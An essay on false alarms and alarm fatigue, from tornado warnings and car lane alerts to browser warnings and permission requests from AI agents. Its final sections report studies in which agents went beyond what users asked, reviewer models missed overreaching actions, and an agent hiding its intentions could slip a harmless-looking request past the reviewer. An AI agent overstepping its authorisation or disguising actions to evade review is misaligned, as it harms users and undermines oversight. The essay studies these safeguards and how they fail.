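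Many participants did not see a false alarm as a failure. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said that false alarms would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though 44% also said they would be more critical of them. These are predictions, and participants may act less cautiously than they predicted.

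In some cases, false alarms may affect behaviour by changing people's trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) studied how false alarms and missed tornadoes affect the credibility of tornado warnings. According to Trainor and colleagues, it linked both to trust in the Weather Service, and linked that trust to how people said they would respond to a future tornado. In Trainor and colleagues' own survey, however, trust in local forecasters did not significantly predict what people had done.

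### When checking first is reasonable

In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% of people said they would look for more information after false alarms before deciding whether to act. The delay could be dangerous when a tornado is close, but sheltering during every warning takes a lot of time. Sutter and Simmons estimate that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth about $3 billion. They value the lives lost to tornadoes, about 59 a year, at $445 million.

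If everyone had sheltered for the whole of every tornado warning, the lives saved would have been worth more than the time spent only if sheltering prevented more than about seven deaths for each one that still occurred. This estimate leaves out injuries and the value of feeling safe. It also treats everyone as equally at risk, but the death rate in mobile homes is at least ten times that in permanent homes. Someone in a mobile home has a much stronger reason to leave for a shelter immediately than someone in a brick house, who may have time to check the radar on television.

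Smaller warning areas reduce this cost without requiring forecasters to miss more tornadoes. Until October 2007, tornado warnings covered whole counties. Forecasters now outline the area the storm threatens. By Cho and Kurdzo's figures, this change reduced the average warned area by about 60%, while the false alarm ratio fell only from 76% to 72%. The ratio therefore doesn't reflect most of the improvement for people who no longer get warnings about distant storms.

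### Giving the probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, varied false alarms in a laboratory. On each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. They then decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate.

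More false alarms made participants less likely to follow the advice, but slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly increase compliance. Adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions. An agency that cannot make its forecasts much more accurate may therefore gain more from stating how uncertain they are than from slightly reducing false alarms.

A probability, like a likelihood alarm, lets people make different decisions depending on how much a missed warning or an unnecessary precaution would harm them. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of ice and the roads stay clear, the forecast was not wrong, so people have less reason to doubt the next one.

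Tornado warnings would be a harder case. Even during a warning, the chance that a tornado will hit a particular house is usually well below 1%, and many people might think this too low to act on. Most households also get far less practice with tornadoes than participants got in the salt experiment, where they could learn what a given probability meant by making the same decision repeatedly and seeing the results.

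### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Ukrainians have lived with frequent air-raid alerts since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used mobile phone location data to measure how people moved after alerts. People responded strongly early in the war, but less so as the war went on. The paper estimated that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later part of the study could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

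The fall in movement is better supported than the casualty estimate, which also depends on how much protection the extra movement would have given. Phone locations can show people leaving home for a shelter, but they don't reliably show moves to an inner corridor away from the windows. If many people switched from shelters to corridors, they lost some protection, but less than the phone data suggest.

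This decline looks more like alarm fatigue than a cry-wolf effect. An alert for a whole region can be correct about an incoming missile even though nothing lands near most of the people who hear it. People who go to a shelter several times a week also lose sleep and working time, and these losses add up over months of war. Alerts for smaller areas could reduce them if officials can predict where the missiles will land.

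### Alerts sent by mistake

Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington state, which lies downstream of a dam and has had many false evacuation alarms. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. Some people may have stayed home because they had already heard that the alarm was false. In a real dam failure, though, waiting could leave people too little time to escape.

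On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, county officials meant to tell residents near one fire to be ready to evacuate, but the message went to phones across the county, which has about ten million residents. US Representative Robert Garcia's report, published that May, found that staff had selected the right area, but the alerting software sent the message without it. The county's emergency management director urged people not to turn off alerts on their phones.

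On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, an automated system that the US Geological Survey operates on the West Coast, sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The system uses ground sensors to detect an earthquake's first, weaker waves, estimates its location and size, and sends alerts before the stronger waves arrive.

Showing that either mistake caused a cry-wolf effect would require data on how people responded to later alerts, or on how many turned alerts off. The Los Angeles error allows a comparison, because people just outside the county faced similar fires but mostly did not get the mistaken message. If, in the following weeks, people inside the county turned off their alerts at a higher rate than those just outside, the mistake would be the most likely reason.

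The two kinds of alert also require very different responses. Evacuating can take hours, so it is sensible to check a doubtful message first if there is time. Getting under a table takes a few seconds and little effort, so it is worth doing even if most earthquake alerts are false. Checking an earthquake alert first is also much riskier, because the shaking may start before people find out whether the alert is real. Tornado warnings in the late 1990s came about nine minutes ahead on average, which left time to turn on the television.

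## Alerts that users can dismiss or switch off: cars, computers and AI agents

People who no longer trust tornado sirens will still hear the next one, but drivers who no longer trust a lane warning can switch it off, losing the true alerts along with the false ones. Computer users can click past a warning or tell the program to stop showing it. Someone who ignores half of all alerts still responds to about half the dangers the system detects, while switching the system off removes its help with all of them.

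Distrust is also harder to reverse once the system is off, because the driver no longer gets the true alerts that could restore trust. In Weibull and colleagues' driving simulator, drivers whose first alert was false had largely caught up with the others after one true alert.

### Four weeks with a road-departure warning

In *Road Departure Crash Warning System Field Operational Test* (2006), LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues lent 78 drivers in and around Detroit cars with two kinds of warning for four weeks each. The lane warning used a camera and sounded or shook the seat when the car drifted over a lane marking. The curve warning used GPS and a digital map to prompt drivers to slow down before a bend. In the first week, the cars recorded the driving but gave no alerts, so the researchers could compare each driver's behaviour with and without the system.

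Drivers received more than 5,700 lane alerts and 3,500 curve alerts. If they drove about the same distance each week, they got roughly nine lane alerts per 100 miles. Their driving changed in several ways once the alerts began.

| Behaviour | Change from the first week |
|---|---|
| Lane changes without a turn signal, freeways | −43% |
| Lane changes without a turn signal, other roads | −24% |
| Times a tyre crossed the lane edge or came within 4 inches of it | −50% |
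| Time spent that close to the edge or beyond it | −63% |

The researchers found no clear change in how drivers took bends.

The lane-departure warning system treated any lane change without a turn signal as a drift, so drivers got unnecessary alerts when they deliberately changed lanes without signalling. Many began signalling to prevent these nuisance alerts. A nuisance alert can therefore improve driving if drivers can avoid it by adopting a good habit.

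Every driver had the silent week first, so some of the improvement in lane-keeping may have come from getting used to an unfamiliar car. Practice is less likely to explain the increase in signalling. The trial could not measure any effect on crashes, because the average US driver has a police-reported road-departure crash about once in 211 years, and the trial's 83,000 miles amount to about seven years of driving.

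Drivers rated 75% of the lane alerts useful, compared with 54% of a sample of curve alerts. They were also more willing to buy the lane warning. Those who did not want the curve warning most often said it would need fewer false alerts.

*Adapting Collision Warnings to Real-Time Estimates of Driver Distraction*, by Smith, Witt and colleagues, compares this trial with an earlier one in which 96 drivers used a forward collision warning for four weeks. The lane warning gave about six times as many alerts per mile, yet drivers rated it more favourably. In the collision warning trial, drivers found 53% of alerts useful when the vehicle ahead stayed in their lane, 33% when the vehicle was in their lane only part of the time, and 14% when the object, such as a bridge or something at the roadside, was never in their lane.

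Smith and colleagues suggest that drivers accepted the lane warning because they could see the line that triggered it and predict when it would sound. Drivers have no such line to show when they are too close to the car ahead. The suggested explanation fits Lees and Lee's finding that drivers kept trusting a system when they could explain its unnecessary alarms. But the two trials used different drivers, cars and signals, so comparing them cannot establish why drivers accepted the lane warning.

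### Which warnings drivers switch off

Drivers in a four-week trial have less reason to switch off an annoying system than owners who will live with it for years. Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have therefore checked the settings of cars that owners brought in for servicing. In the first such study, of 184 Hondas, one car had its forward collision warning off and two-thirds had their lane warning off, according to Automotive Fleet's *Many Drivers Turn Off Lane Departure Warning* (2016).

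In 2016, a survey of nine makes found lane systems switched on in 51% of cars. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, report that in 2023 they were on in 87% of 2,384 cars from six makes, ranging from 56% to 99% by make.

The systems had also changed between the surveys. Almost all the newer cars could warn the driver and also steer or brake gently to stay in their lane. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that a little more than half of them had the off switch in a settings menu, whereas only one model in the earlier survey did. Many also used vibration, which seems to annoy drivers less than beeps, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. Some of the increase in use may therefore reflect better alerts, and some may reflect drivers who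 dislike the system but have not found the menu. Those drivers still get the warnings, but a high rate of use is weak evidence that drivers trust them.

Speed warnings are also less likely to be on if they are audible. Cox and colleagues found visual speed warnings on in 70% of cars, but audible ones on in only 14% of the cars that offered them.

Surveys give a less favourable picture of lane systems. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 45% of drivers say they have turned off lane-keeping assist, which steers the car back towards the centre of the lane. In Australia, one in five drivers with assistance features have switched at least one off. These figures may be consistent with the 87% that Cox and colleagues observed, because a driver who once turned a system off may have it on today. Many systems also switch themselves back on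 when the car starts, and Cox and colleagues excluded those systems.

Drivers accept some systems that interrupt them. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners of Subarus with a camera that detects distraction and drowsiness said they used it most or all of the time.

### How a warning with many nuisance alerts prevents crashes

Haghani and colleagues cite US data in which forward collision warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, and automatic emergency braking by 50%. Such figures come from comparing crash records of cars with and without the system. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy safety equipment, which would make it look more effective than it is.

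A rough calculation shows that a collision warning system can reduce crashes even if very few of its alerts prevent one. At 14 alerts per 1,000 miles, the rate in the collision warning trial, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year gets about 170 alerts annually. Suppose that a driver without the warning would hit the back of another vehicle about once in 117 years. A 27% reduction would then prevent one crash in about 430 years of driving, or about one for every 70,000 alerts. Newer systems may alert less often, but the number of alerts per prevented crash would still be very large.

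Such a system can be worthwhile because a needless alert usually draws no more than a glance from the driver, while a crash can be fatal. An alert's value also depends on where the driver is looking. Smith and colleagues describe a study that recorded drivers in 100 cars. In 11 of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, the driver was looking away just before or as the trouble began. They also report that attentive drivers in a simulator released the accelerator no sooner with a warning than without one. So a driver can find almost every alert useless and still need the one that comes while they are glancing at a phone.

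That benefit requires the system to be on. Cox and colleagues found automatic emergency braking enabled in 93% of the cars they could check. Lane warnings have had less effect, reducing lane-departure crashes by an estimated 3% to 11%, and Cox and colleagues think low use is part of the reason. If half of the equipped cars in the crash records had the warning off, an 11% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 22% among those with it on. This assumes that the two groups of drivers were otherwise equally likely to crash. Drivers who switch the warning off may be the ones who drift or fail to signal most, in which case they would lose more protection than the average driver would.

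Carmakers have made some of these systems harder to switch off. Most of the makes in the 2023 study no longer let drivers disable automatic braking, or they turn it back on whenever the car starts. This protects drivers who would otherwise disable the system permanently after one bad experience, but it leaves those who get many false alerts with no remedy except to ignore them.

### Browser warnings

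Web browsers interrupt people with a warning when they are about to open a page that may be dangerous, and the user can leave or click through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data collected by Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million of these warnings. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings of malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. The gap between the browsers was much wider for certificate warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. People clicked through a third of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

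Design probably explains much of this gap. Firefox required more clicks to continue, and by default it saved the user's decision, so a person who returned to the same site saw no second warning, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on later visits. Repetition may have taught Chrome users to click without reading. It also inflated Chrome's rate, because someone who visited one badly configured site five times could add five click-throughs to the count.

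Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make leaving the site more prominent than continuing (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, *Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). Nearly 30% more of all users turned back, but the researchers did not succeed in making the threat easy to understand. Because most certificate warnings come from harmless errors, and the redesign gave users no better way to tell which warnings to believe, many of the additional users who turned back probably gave up a safe page.

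### What security analysts call a false positive

Computer security analysts deal with such alerts all day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. They complained of very high rates of false positives, but attributed most of them to what the paper calls benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detects something unusual that has a legitimate cause. For example, an administrator who copies a large database at night may set off a data-theft alarm.

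An alert about an administrator's planned database copy is a nuisance alert, so a more accurate sensor would not remove it. The software would need information showing that the copy was planned. An analyst can silence the rule for that kind of activity, but then a thief could copy the same database without setting off an alert.

AI can sort such alerts before an analyst sees them, so a machine makes the same choice instead. Chowdhury and Tanvir's 2026 simulation involved no real analysts. The most direct recent evidence on what happens when AI takes over such decisions comes from AI agents.

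### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for approval before taking an action that could do harm. Each request is a warning that the action may be dangerous. Most of these actions are harmless, so the base rate is low.

Users approve nearly all of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports an approval rate of 93% for its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. As with doctors who override drug alerts, a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they do not agree to everything.

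Anthropic tested whether people notice a harmful permission request by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

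This decline looks like a cry-wolf effect or alarm fatigue within a single session, but the experiment cannot separate the two because each harmless request added to both. The testers worked in a test environment where they had little to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also testing a product meant to replace the testers' judgement. Even so, the refusal rate was so low that it would have to rise a lot before the requests offered much protection.

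Two other experiments found more resistance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

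| Experiment | Harmful or unauthorised requests | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a session of routine requests | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |

People approved requests most often when harmful ones were rarest, as one would expect if they adjust to the share of requests that deserve refusal. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Some of the unauthorised actions in Yan's study were also welcome. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post saying the user was travelling only 21% of the time.

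Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of these, 48% said they read an agent's requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

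In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review can miss a harmful action, because an action can delete a file or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users of agents both hear of more incidents and face more requests.

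Many users eventually turn off approval requests, as drivers do with lane warnings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some now watch the agent work instead of approving its actions in advance, though others may have stopped watching. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do to the files.

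### Making each request more informative

Hossain and colleagues tried to make dangerous requests easier to recognise. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent puts the full invoice records into a file, then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows what the file contains.

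Four groups of 20 people saw increasingly helpful requests. The first group got a short description of the action, and the second also got its exact details. The third also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, with a statement of what the action would cause and links to the evidence.

| Request | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
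|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Instructions and log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| Statement of consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

People got better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, rather than just refusing more of everything. Their d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the statement of consequences. Most of the gain came from the extra facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

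Each decision took twice as long with the best design as with the short description. That is manageable for 12 requests, but a user who faces hundreds a day would probably stop reading. A design like this therefore suits a few important requests better than many routine ones.

### Fewer requests

Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of requests. Some of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11. However, the agent carried out more unauthorised actions, because participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions that reached them. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

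For another group, a model let eight of the 11 authorised actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unauthorised ones. Filtering raised the share of requests that deserved refusal from 39% to 70%. This group approved 46% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action, although people should have refused more if they were responding to the higher share. A session of 18 actions may have been too short for them to learn that the remaining requests were more serious, or they may have assumed that the model had already checked them.

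Developers have also replaced most requests for the user's approval with a decision by a second AI model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that OpenAI uses for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can do limited damage, and needs approval to act outside it. In an illustration based on internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user faced three requests instead of 720.

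Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews what the first one flagged. On real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The second check also lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have stopped, as usually happens when an alert threshold is made stricter.

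False alarms do less harm in this arrangement because the agent usually responds by trying something safer, without disturbing the user. The designer can therefore accept more false alarms than a person would tolerate.

### When the replacement misses

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, far more than the testers did. It missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90% of artificial cases of the same kind.

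The loss depends on how carefully the user whom the model replaces checks actions. If an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions, a model that misses 17% lets 17 through, a user like Anthropic's testers lets through about 86, and a very careful user might let through five. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and recommends that users still review high-stakes changes themselves.

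Keeping the human check alongside auto mode would have added little in the experiment. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. But those testers saw a long series of mostly harmless requests. Users might check more carefully if they saw only the few actions that a model flagged as doubtful, although Yan's experiment provides no evidence of this.

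Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so differences in the users' work could explain part of the gap.

When a reviewing model misses a dangerous action, the user gets no request and has no particular reason to look. Participants in the chemical plant experiments had the same problem with green lights. The model's errors may also be less scattered than those of tired users, because a weakness in a shared model affects everyone whose agent tries the same thing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses harm done inside, and an agent hiding its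 intentions could make a request that looked harmless.

Wu and colleagues asked what would justify giving agents more freedom, and more than half of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. Backups and restricted access still work when both the model and the user fail to notice a dangerous action. However, they do little once a message has gone to the wrong person, so the user's attention matters most for requests to approve actions that can't be undone.
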